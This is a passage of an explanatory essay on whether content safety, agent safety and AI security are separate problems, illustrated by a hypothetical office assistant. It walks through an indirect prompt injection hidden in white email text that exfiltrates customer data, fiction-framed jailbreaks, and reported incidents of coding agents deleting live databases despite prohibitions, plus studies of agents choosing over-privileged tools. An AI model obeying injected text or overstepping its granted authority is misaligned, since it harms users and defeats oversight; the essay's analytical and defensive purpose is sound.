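# Content Safety, Agent Safety and AI System Security: Whether to Treat Them as Separate Problems

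## Three questions about one AI system

Content safety, agent safety and AI system security are three standards for judging an AI system. Content safety is about whether the text, images or other material a model produces is itself harmful. Agent safety, which some authors call action safety, is about whether a system's actions stay within what its user wanted and allowed, whether or not anyone is attacking it. AI system security is about whether the model, and the tools, data, credentials and software around it, can withstand people who try to break or misuse them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether these are separate problems that need separate methods and staff, or parts of one problem.

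The question matters more with AI agents than it did when most people used AI as a chatbot that could only reply. In an agent, a model plans and takes actions through tools, often with little human supervision.

Suppose a company gives an AI office assistant access to its email and customer database. The assistant runs on a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The model produces only text, but some of that text is tool calls, which are structured commands that make other software act, for example by sending an email or deleting a record. The assistant's granted authority is the set of actions and data that the company has allowed it to use. Now suppose the assistant fails in three ways.

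### The letter

An employee with a grudge asks the assistant for a letter warning other firms that a former supplier's director has been convicted of fraud. The director has no such conviction, but the assistant produces a well-written letter anyway.

The harm lies in the text itself, which would damage the director just as much if a person had written it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a position paper from the University of Southern California, lists defamation as a content harm, along with toxic language, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing. Here the employee and the model both caused the harm, because the employee asked for the letter and the model wrote it. If the employee had asked for a neutral letter and the model had invented the conviction, only the model would be at fault, but the harm would still be in the text.

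The usual check is refusal, in which the model declines a request. Refusal is the main behaviour that content-safety training produces and content-safety tests measure. The system may also have a guardrail, a check placed around a model that inspects or blocks its inputs, outputs or tool calls. Here the guardrail would be a filter on the finished letter. Defamation is difficult for both checks because the text doesn't show whether the accusation against the director is false. The same sentence might be lawful if it were about someone with a real conviction. A colleague who knows the supplier and reads the draft before it goes out may be a better check.

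Responsibility for these checks varies. The model's developer handles refusal training, often through a policy or "trust and safety" team. At the company that uses the assistant, the legal or communications department is usually responsible for what goes out under the company's name.

### The deletion

Another employee asks the assistant to remove duplicate entries from the customer list. The assistant matches records by name, so it treats two customers called Maria Santos as one person, and it repeats the mistake a few hundred times. It deletes live accounts along with the true duplicates.

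Nobody attacked the system, and the employee's request was sensible. A content filter would find only commands such as "delete record 4471", which contain nothing offensive. The harm lies in the difference between what the employee allowed and what the assistant did, and Li and Zhao base a formal account of action harm on this difference. It happened because the assistant misread the task and somebody had earlier given it a credential that could delete any record.

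A misreading of this kind may be a simple error rather than misalignment, in which a model that has not been attacked pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines misalignment as a propensity, so one botched clean-up is weak evidence of it.

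Refusal is little use here, since the employee wanted the job done. Limits on what the assistant can do could have caught the mistake. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. If the assistant had been able to mark duplicates but not erase them, it would have produced a wrong list for someone to correct. Requiring a person's approval before any bulk deletion would also have helped, as would a delay during which staff could undo it. The engineers who set up the assistant and the database administrator who issues its credentials are usually responsible for these checks.

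Something similar happened in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent, a Cursor coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

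The fullest account of how the deletion happened comes from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. It found an access token, which works much like a password, on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion. The token carried the widest access Railway offers. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions ordered through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. Railway has an interest in publicizing its fixes, but Abdelwahab also concedes that its set-up process made the over-broad token the easiest one to create.

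A similar incident preceded the PocketOS one. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had apparently wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The project was under a declared freeze on changes at the time. In both incidents, the agent had the means to break a prohibition that was in force.

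### The incoming email

A stranger emails the company about an invoice. Below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, are instructions for the assistant to look up the customer list and send it to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text along with everything else, follows the instructions, and sends the list.

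This is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads turn it against the person it works for. The harm is that a stranger has data the company was supposed to protect. The stranger caused it without a password and without logging in. The weakness that allowed it is in the design of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model receives its developer's instructions and the contents of an email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two. The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an attacker gets a privileged program to use its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

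Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that such a theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. The office assistant has all three, as would most useful office assistants. Removing any one of these capabilities blocks this attack. For instance, the company could stop the assistant from writing to unfamiliar addresses in any session where it has read mail from outside. David C similarly recommends that a model handling someone's text have no more privileges than the company would give that person.

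The security team is usually responsible for this check, though it may need the engineers to rebuild the product. It cannot meet that responsibility just by buying a filter. David C tells security teams and their organisation's risk owners to expect some risk of injection to remain whatever product they install. Willison is harsher about guardrail products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

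Security specialists sort this kind of damage under three headings. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means that data and software stay accurate and nobody changes them without permission. Availability means that users can reach systems and data when they need them. The theft of the customer list was a loss of confidentiality.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a real office assistant, has had this problem more than once. In 2025, researchers disclosed an email-borne flaw called EchoLeak, which Microsoft patched. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, described three more ways an email could make Copilot leak data, even if the recipient never opened it. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato Networks, the security firm behind the work, knows of no customer who lost data, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot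 Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the assistant had declined to write the defamatory letter and the employee had then asked for it as a scene in a novel, that would have been a jailbreak. The user is attacking the developer's rules, and if anyone gets hurt, it is probably a third party, in this case the director.

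In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The employee's request for a summary of the mail was legitimate, and somebody else attacked through the email. Security specialists call this form "indirect" because the attacker has no direct access to the system.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Willison (2024) complained that people were using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. He thinks this confusion does practical harm. A developer who takes prompt injection to mean getting a chatbot to give out a napalm recipe may dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor, and then ship an email assistant that strangers can control.

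Not everyone has adopted Willison's usage. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) wrote that he had long treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an online discussion changed his mind. Two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS, still classify jailbreaking under prompt injection, as the vendor Pillar Security points out. Academic usage is inconsistent too. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) wrote *AI Safety vs. AI Security* to clarify terminology, but their example of prompt injection is one Willison would call a jailbreak: an attacker forces a model past its safety filters to produce malicious code or disinformation.

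### Where the questions overlap

The letter, the deletion and the stolen list cannot be assigned one each to content safety, agent safety and security, because the injection in the email involves all three. The injection is text, so a content filter might catch it on the way in. It works by causing an action, a message sent to an address that no employee approved, so a limit on actions might stop it on the way out. It also exploits a weakness in the system, which makes it a security matter throughout. The same text can do very different amounts of damage depending on the system around the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that an injection which yields misleading text from a chatbot can make a tool-using agent run unauthorised code or give away data.

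The deletion also fits more than one category. Nobody attacked the database, but the company lost accurate records and the use of them, which a security specialist would recognise as failures of integrity and availability. NIST, the American standards agency, takes this view in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It lists among the security risks of agents uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because they pursue misaligned objectives.

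Sending the letter is also an action by the assistant, and it puts the letter in front of the people whose opinion of the director it could change. Li and Zhao count leaked secrets as a content harm, which would also cover the stolen customer list.

The checks overlap as much as the harms do. A credential that doesn't allow an assistant to delete or export records protects the company whether the assistant makes a mistake or is hijacked. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agent safety depends on the safe design of an agent's prompts, tools and environment as well as on the model. Most of that design work would be familiar to a security engineer.

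### Where the words came from

Some of the confusion comes from the history of the term "AI safety", which became the name of a field after about 2005. Lin and colleagues trace the field to worries about a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and to the problem of keeping such a machine controllable and acting in humanity's interest. The field's founders had little interest in whether chatbots were rude. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors, brought the subject closer to existing technology. It dealt with accidents in machine-learning systems, and the deleted customer records would fit quite well among them. The problems it covered included harmful side effects and the difficulty of supervising a system at scale, and it treated security as a related but distinct field.

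Content moderation began with websites and social networks, which had to decide which posts to take down. When chatbots reached the public, developers had to make the same decision about their own models' output, so they trained models to refuse and filtered what got through. This work was also called AI safety, and a chatbot's refusal is the only part of AI safety that many users have seen. Lin and colleagues list moderation filters among the field's mechanisms, alongside methods for aligning a model with human values.

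Security is the oldest of the three and comes from computing. Least privilege dates from the 1970s. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and David C recalls that it took a decade of break-ins before web developers adopted better defaults. He fears prompt injection will follow the same course. Security people brought the habit of assuming an adversary, and Lin and colleagues base their definitions on it, using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack.

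Official usage is still changing. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, which is broad enough to cover everything the office assistant did. It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. In 2025, the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

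### The two views

Some researchers want to keep the problems separate because each has its own kind of harm and its own remedy. They argue that applying one problem's remedy to another fails or makes matters worse. Li and Zhao hold the strong version of this view, calling it a category error to protect agents by training them to refuse. Others want to manage the problems together, because a single incident often involves all of them and an organisation that divides the work may leave some risks that no team covers. Qi and colleagues lean this way, arguing that people must judge an agent's trustworthiness at the level of the whole system. Lin and colleagues combine the two positions by drawing a firm line between safety and security while calling for an integrated approach to both.

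Part of the dispute depends on facts about models. If a model that has learned to decline harmful requests in conversation also avoids harmful tool calls, then content-safety training already provides some agent safety, and the case for treating the two separately is weaker. If training can keep an agent within its granted authority even under attack, the model's developer can do much of the security work for everyone who uses the model. If only software outside the model can do that, companies like the one with the office assistant will have to do more of the work themselves.

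Lawmakers have to decide whether existing rules for AI models and products cover what agents do, or whether agents need their own rules. Governments have to decide whether a public AI institute would do better work if it dealt only with security. The people who write industry standards and those who investigate incidents have to classify each failure, even when it fits several categories.

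## The case for separating the three problems

People who want to treat content safety, agent safety and security as separate problems mainly use two criteria. Li and Zhao distinguish the problems by whether the harm lies in a model's text or in the authority behind its actions. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by whether anyone is attacking the system.

### Where the harm lies

Li and Zhao treat content harm as a function only of the text a model emits, written h_c(out(a)), where out(a) is the text of response a. Someone could therefore judge the harm from the text alone, without knowing who asked for it or what software was running. Instructions for making a weapon are a clear example. If all content harm works this way, a model can learn to recognize it from texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and refusal is a sound remedy because withholding the text prevents the harm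 completely.

Actions are different because their harm depends on two facts outside the text. One is the authority an action exercises, auth(a), such as which records a command can reach and what it can do to them. The other is the authority the user granted, A. Both are sets. An action stays within bounds if auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning the user allowed everything the action uses, and is over-privileged otherwise. In Li and Zhao's example, the harm done by the command delete_user(7731) depends on whether anyone allowed the deletion of user 7731, and the command doesn't contain that information.

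The source of an instruction, which Li and Zhao call its provenance, also matters. When the office assistant sends the customer list to an outside address, the command could look exactly the same whether an employee asked for it or a stranger hid the request in an email.

Li and Zhao conclude that refusal is the wrong basic tool for agents because it can only stop an action or let it through. Neither would have served the employee who wanted only the duplicates removed. They want to limit the scope of each action, following the principle of least privilege. Refusal then becomes the extreme case in which the permitted scope is empty. They would have a separate program store A, compare each proposed action with it, and then permit the action, narrow it or refer it to a person.

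They go further with two claims they present as falsifiable. The first is that safety training can make an agent less safe, for which they cite their own earlier experiments on models trained to resist injection. The second is that no training on inputs and outputs can make a model respect the limits of its authority, because the information it would need is missing. Other researchers have also found gaps between what models say and what they do. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports cases in which a model refused a request in words but carried it out through tool calls.

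### Why a refusal score misses excess access

The argument also applies to how people test agents. According to Li and Zhao, the usual test labels each request y as benign or malicious and records whether the model refused, with ref(a) = 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The model earns a point for refusing a malicious request or complying with a benign one. In place of this single score, they propose three coordinates, each worth 1 or 0:

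- Competence, C, is 1 if the response accomplishes the user's true intent, i.
- Restraint, R, is 1 if auth(a) ⊆ A.
- Resistance, B, is 1 if the response does not obey adversarial control, whether that comes from a malicious request or an injected instruction.

A response has "action alignment", written S*, only if all three are 1.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise the contracts in a folder called Suppliers. The assistant has one tool that reads a single named folder and another that reads every file in the company's account. The request covers only the Suppliers folder, but either tool would let the assistant write the same accurate summary.

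| | Reads the Suppliers folder | Reads the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the request, y | benign | benign |
| Refusal, ref(a) | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse-or-comply score | 1 | 1 |
| Competence, C | 1 | 1 |
| Restraint, R | 1 | 0 |
| Resistance, B | 1 | 1 |
| Action alignment, S* | 1 | 0 |

The refuse-or-comply score uses only ref(a) and y, which are the same in both columns, so the score must be the same too. The same is true of any formula that uses only those two inputs, however many test cases it averages over. The employee gets a good summary either way and has no reason to complain. But if one of the contracts contained a hidden instruction to send out whatever the assistant had read, an assistant that had opened the whole account could leak far more.

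The proof is sound but narrow, since a test that records which tool an agent chose can detect the difference. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, with 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can all complete the task, but three carry more privilege than the task needs. The other three sometimes fail with a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, which gives the agent a reason to try something else. Six of the eleven models tested chose a higher-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios.

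Yang and colleagues then applied AgentAlign, an existing method for training agents to refuse harmful tasks, to two small models. On a separate test of harmful requests, one model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, while its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Two small models are not much evidence, but the result is what one would expect if avoiding unnecessary privileges and refusing harmful tasks were separate skills.

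An agent's competence can also be a poor guide to its restraint. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The first call to each ordinary tool always failed. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4% of the tasks, but only 11.8% without using a higher-privilege tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a higher-privilege tool in just 7.9% of scenarios but completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and stopped to report the problem. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that operate ordinary computer applications. Among the agents best at finishing tasks, completion rank was almost uncorrelated with rank on avoiding leaks of personal data.

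Li and Zhao also blame the refuse-or-comply score for the idea of an "alignment tax", the loss of ability that developers accept in exchange for safety. The score uses refusal to measure resistance to attacks, so a model that refuses more looks both safer and less useful. But an agent that ignored an injected instruction and finished its summary would be both safe and useful. The scoring method explains some of the apparent trade-off, but probably not all of it. When Parkinson and colleagues measured restraint and completion separately, the prompt that most reduced premature use of powerful tools also lowered completion by about five percentage points on two of the larger models.

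### Whether anyone is attacking

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit, whereas a safety problem can arise without an adversary.

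They explain the difference with two ways of protecting a message. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, which is a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with the one Alice sent. If noise has changed a few characters, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob knows to ask for the message again.

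Now suppose Eve wants to alter the message on its way. The method for computing a checksum is public, so she can change the text, compute a new checksum, and send Bob both, and his check will pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key she shares only with Bob. Eve can still change the text, but without the key she can't produce a matching code.

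The same difference affects what a company can learn from testing an AI system. Tests on ordinary email are a good guide to how often the office assistant will make mistakes, but a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks. If the assistant misreads one ordinary email in a thousand, the company can estimate how many mistakes it will make in a year. But if one malicious email in a thousand gets past its defences, an attacker can keep trying until one works and then send that one to every company with the same assistant.

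Lin and colleagues argue that the two problems therefore need different methods. For safety, they list training on human feedback, testing under unfamiliar conditions, tools for understanding a model's decisions, and shutdown mechanisms. For security, they list access control, encryption, input sanitisation, and defences against model theft and tampering with training data. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions and still have brakes that a hacker can take over. A medical system may protect patient records perfectly and still give bad diagnoses because its training data is biased.

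Proponents also expect separation to help with staffing, funding and regulation. Safety rules could concentrate on testing before release, and security rules on cybersecurity standards and incident response. In the forum post *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance at a large European company reports that most of the policymakers they had spoken to thought of alignment as "some sort of security ideal". An official who misses the distinction in this way might think that a cybersecurity requirement also dealt with a model that misunderstands its instructions.

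However, the tools in the message analogy partly overlap. An authentication code also detects noise, because a garbled message fails the check just as a forged one does. If Alice uses the code, she doesn't need the checksum. But the authentication code can't repair the message. Error-correcting codes, which Lin and colleagues include among the safety tools, let Bob recover the original text from a slightly damaged copy.

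AI agents have a similar asymmetry. A narrow credential guards against both mistakes and attacks, but it doesn't help the assistant distinguish between two customers named Maria Santos. This asymmetry is a better argument for separate expertise than the claim that each set of tools works only on its own problem.

### How the two lines combine

The two lines together produce four kinds of case, which the office assistant can illustrate.

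| | Nobody is attacking | Somebody is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm is in the text** | The model invents a fraud conviction in a letter | An employee gets a false accusation past the model's refusal by calling it a scene in a novel |
| **The harm is in the authority used** | The assistant deletes live customer accounts by mistake | Hidden text in an email makes the assistant send out the customer list |

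Li and Zhao divide this table by row, and Lin and colleagues divide it by column. Using both divisions at once produces the three problems. Content safety covers harmful text and agent safety covers excess authority, whether or not there is an attacker. Security covers attacks, including some outside the table, such as stealing the model.

The invented scene therefore belongs to both content safety and security, and the stolen customer list to both agent safety and security. Someone who favours separation can accept this overlap, because teaching a model which letters to decline is different work from searching for ways around its refusals, even though both are meant to stop the same letter.

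The two accounts disagree most about users who misuse a system. In the original example, the employee with a grudge asked for the false letter and got it. Li and Zhao would call this a content harm, whoever asked. Lin and colleagues have more trouble placing it. The employee intended the harm, which doesn't fit their definition of safety well, but didn't break into anything or trick the model. Their list for chatbots puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing intentional misuse, such as producing disinformation, under security, so the letter could go under either heading.

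Other authors put misuse in other places:

- *For Policy’s Sake* files jailbreaks under security, which it defines as protecting AI from malicious people. It also files there agents that copy themselves out of a company's systems, although that needs no malicious person.
- Willison calls something prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, according to the definition quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. The employee's plain request for a letter would not qualify.
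- *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) goes by the direction of the harm, with safety covering what a system does to the world and security covering what malicious outsiders do to the system. The letter would be a safety problem, while the hidden text in the email would begin as a security problem and could end as a safety one.
- *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security, adopts a similar line and credits it to Bloomfield and Rushby.
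- *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses "safety" for all unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", so security is a part of safety.

Misuse also exposes a gap in Li and Zhao's formula. Suppose a departing employee with full rights over the customer database tells the assistant, out of spite, to wipe it. The employee is authorized to delete the records, so R = 1. If the assistant obeys, it accomplishes the employee's intent, so C = 1, but it has followed a malicious request, so B = 0. If it refuses, B = 1 but C = 0. No response scores 1 on all three, including the refusal that most people would want.

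Li and Zhao could fix this by counting only legitimate intentions towards competence. The change to the formula would be small, but they would be conceding that refusal is the right response to some requests for action. Someone or something would also have to judge whether the employee's purpose was legitimate. Content-safety training tries to teach models to make such judgements, so the two problems would share more than the term "category error" suggests.

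### Does content harm depend only on the text?

Some of the content harms that Li and Zhao list don't fit their own definition. Defamation is one, because a reader can't tell from the letter about the supplier's director whether its accusation is false. Leaked secrets are a harder case for their definition. A list of salaries does no harm in a summary for the head of personnel but may do a lot in a reply to a stranger, who has no permission to see it. The harm depends on the relation between an output and an authorisation, which is how Li and Zhao define the harm of an action.

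Advice can also be safe for one reader and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to common questions about health and money. Another model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular user, whose profile was written by someone with professional experience in the field. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

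The exact numbers may be unreliable because Kempermann and colleagues didn't formally check the rating model against human experts, but the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. In a second experiment, they gave the answering model up to five facts about the user along with the question. This did not fully close the gap either.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tested whether models adjust when they do have information about the user. Its benchmark pairs user profiles with requests that would be harmless from most people. In one example, a person with alcohol use disorder asks an agent to buy beer. The 18 models tested, all now old, refused an average of 18.6% of the requests marked as harmful for that user. Some of those markings are debatable. For instance, explaining how to start a fire quickly is marked as harmful for someone with an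 arson conviction, even if that person is going camping. One can disagree with such markings and still accept that the user's circumstances sometimes matter.

OpenAI's change of training method supports both sides. Its older method taught models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate a weakness of this method with two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so anyone who wanted the details for a bad purpose could get them by wording the request neutrally.

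For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the answer. During training, each answer to a safety-related request earned a reward r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer that clearly broke the policy scored s = 0 and earned nothing, however helpful it was. An answer that left out the dangerous details could still earn a good reward. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this method made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as before on plainly malicious ones.

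This is close to Li and Zhao's picture of content safety, in which the harm is in what the text would let someone do. But OpenAI kept an exception. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. The models that assign the rewards also receive the user's request, not just the answer. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) applies the same idea in a test that keeps a task fixed and changes the apparent intent behind it. The right response may be full help, limited help or a refusal, depending on that intent. Some models changed their behaviour after only a minor rewording.

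Li and Zhao list the boundary between content and action among their open problems, so they don't claim to have settled every case. They could also reply that although context affects how much harm a text does, the harm still reaches people through the text. Declining to give a vulnerable person bad financial advice prevents the harm from that advice, but a customer list stays messy if an agent declines to remove the duplicates.

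That reply is compatible with most of what they say about remedies, but it means accepting that content harm depends on more than the output. The two kinds of harm then differ in degree rather than in basic structure, in how much information a model needs beyond the text and how often it has that information.

### Is the granted authority really missing?

Li and Zhao's argument that training can't work requires granted authority to be absent from the model's input as well as its output. It is usually absent from the output, which is enough to defeat a filter that reads only the output. But whether it is absent from the input depends on what people put there. For example, a company could tell its assistant, in the standing instructions that come before every conversation, that it may read the Suppliers folder and nothing else.

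Their evidence on this point is weaker than it looks. They cite the FORTIS benchmark to show that models exceed their authority in ordinary use because nothing the models read tells them its limits. But FORTIS withholds the privilege levels from the models by design, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, so it can't show what models would do if they were told those levels.

Parkinson and colleagues tested part of this directly. In one scenario, an agent must change one employee's listed manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with the usual checks and a log entry. A more powerful tool writes straight to the database and skips the checks, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10", and compared this with no label, an instruction to use the least privilege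 necessary, the label and instruction together, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time.

The privilege labels made models less likely to turn to a powerful tool too early. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios in which this happened fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. The irrelevant labels produced no such reduction on any model, so the content of the labels mattered. But on most models, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. In one example, the agent tried all three ordinary tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used the same powerful tool it had used without labels. Retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

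The label and the instruction together did better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither. This fits Li and Zhao's formula. The labels give the model information about auth(a) and the instruction gives it a rough idea of A, so it has some information about both sides of the comparison. Yet even with the best set-up, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks without a powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-overhead addition to outside enforcement, not a replacement for it.

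So missing information is part of the explanation, but models also exceed limits they have been given, as the PocketOS agent did. This supports Li and Zhao's case for outside checks but weakens their explanation of why those checks are necessary.

Training can also do more than their second claim implies. Yang and colleagues trained models on examples of choosing the least powerful tool sufficient for a task, then used reinforcement learning to reward that choice. On scenarios outside the training set, Qwen3-8B chose a more powerful tool than necessary 27.0% of the time, down from 64.9%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

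Li and Zhao could reply that the model had only learned to avoid tools whose descriptions mention administrators or skipped checks. This is possible, because the training scenarios followed the same design as the test. Li and Zhao could also reply that no company should accept an agent that takes too much access in more than a quarter of cases. Both replies are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim than their paper's claim that this kind of method is "structurally incapable" of producing safe action.

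Li and Zhao make the better argument for outside enforcement more briefly: a separate program applies its rules mechanically, so it can't learn misleading shortcuts. This would be a good reason to use one even if the model had a perfect description of its authority. If the assistant may read only the Suppliers folder, a program that blocks every other folder will work whether the assistant tries to open one by mistake, under an attacker's control or to finish its task.

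The program still needs A in a form it can apply. A folder is easy to specify, but "remove the duplicates" is not. When the assistant proposes to delete record 4471, the program would have to determine whether that record is a duplicate, which is what the assistant got wrong. Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks first among their open problems. Until someone solves it, an outside check on a task like this can limit the number of deletions or ask a person to approve them, but the assistant or the person still has to work out which Maria Santos records are duplicates.

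## The case for managing them together

People who want to manage content safety, agent safety and security together mostly accept that accidents and attacks are different, but they object to building teams, tests and laws around the difference. Some want one process for managing all of an AI system's risks, because failures in one category spread to others. Others borrow from the engineering of aircraft and hospitals, and think it makes little sense to call a model safe before anyone knows what it will be connected to.

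### How a failure changes category

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, a 2024 preprint by Xiangyu Qi and 24 co-authors, is an early statement of the first position. It distinguishes harm a system does from harm that outsiders do to it, but explains how the second can lead to the first. An attacker breaks some property the system depends on, the system behaves abnormally, and people around it get hurt. With the stolen customer list, people might get hurt a month later, when fraudsters who know what the customers bought start calling them.

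Xiangyu Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety, and they also apply this to refusal training. Developers do useful safety work when they train a model to decline harmful requests and test it with plainly worded ones. But a determined person will keep trying after the first refusal, so developers also need to defend the refusal against attempts to get around it. Qi and colleagues advise people who test models by attacking them to state which sort of user they are imitating, because early tests seldom included the attacks that security researchers take for granted.

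Accidental flaws can also give attackers a way in, as Lin and colleagues describe even though they separate safety from security by intent. For instance, a propagandist can exploit a model's predictable biases, and an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate. The assistant's practice of matching customers by name is such a flaw. So far it has only caused accidental deletions, but someone who learned of it could open an account as Maria Santos, wait for the assistant to merge the "duplicates", and log in to find the real Maria Santos's address and order history. A fix for one problem may also create a new safety or security problem.

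Separate teams could each do their job and still miss the email attack. Suppose the team responsible for the assistant's behaviour tests it on a thousand ordinary emails and is pleased that it acts on requests in them, such as a client's request to move a meeting to Tuesday. The security team checks passwords, software updates and the mail server, and finds nothing wrong. The communications department reads a sample of the summaries and finds them accurate and polite. Nobody has asked whether a stranger should be able to give the assistant orders by email, because the first team sees acting on emailed requests as a feature and the other two have no reason to look at it.

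### What a broad definition does and doesn't cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts accidents and attacks under one heading by defining safety to cover both malfunctions and misuse. It defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when users deliberately try to make the system act harmfully. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore part of safety, although the glossary uses "security" more narrowly, for resistance to technical interference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise includes a chapter on "trustworthy, secure and reliable" systems in its agenda for safety research.

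Such a definition is attractive because nobody can use it to exclude a harm from a safety programme just because someone intended the harm. The grudge letter, which was hard to classify when harms were divided by intent, counts as unsafe under this definition.

But a report that defines safety broadly may not cover everything its definition includes. The 2026 edition of the International Report is deliberately narrower than the 2025 one. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and largely leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other assessments. The theft of the customer list fits the report's definition of a safety failure, but privacy is one of the subjects it largely leaves out.

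Xiangyu Qi and colleagues worry about a related misunderstanding. Researchers might ask a government for "AI safety" rules and assume these will cover attacks, while officials from a field where safety means preventing accidents might write rules only about accidents. Both groups would think they had agreed, but no rule would cover attacks.

American medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under federal quality rules, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a 2022 law then required them to. AI developers have similarly overlooked security. When Xiangyu Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. The imbalance is hard to dismiss, although counting words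 is a crude test and the report dates from 2023.

These examples weaken the case for merging the categories completely. The device makers had a general duty to manage risk, but they dealt with hackers only when a separate duty explicitly required it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues draw the same lesson, so they ask for a joint process that names both objectives rather than treating one as part of the other.

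### Why one process still needs two measurements

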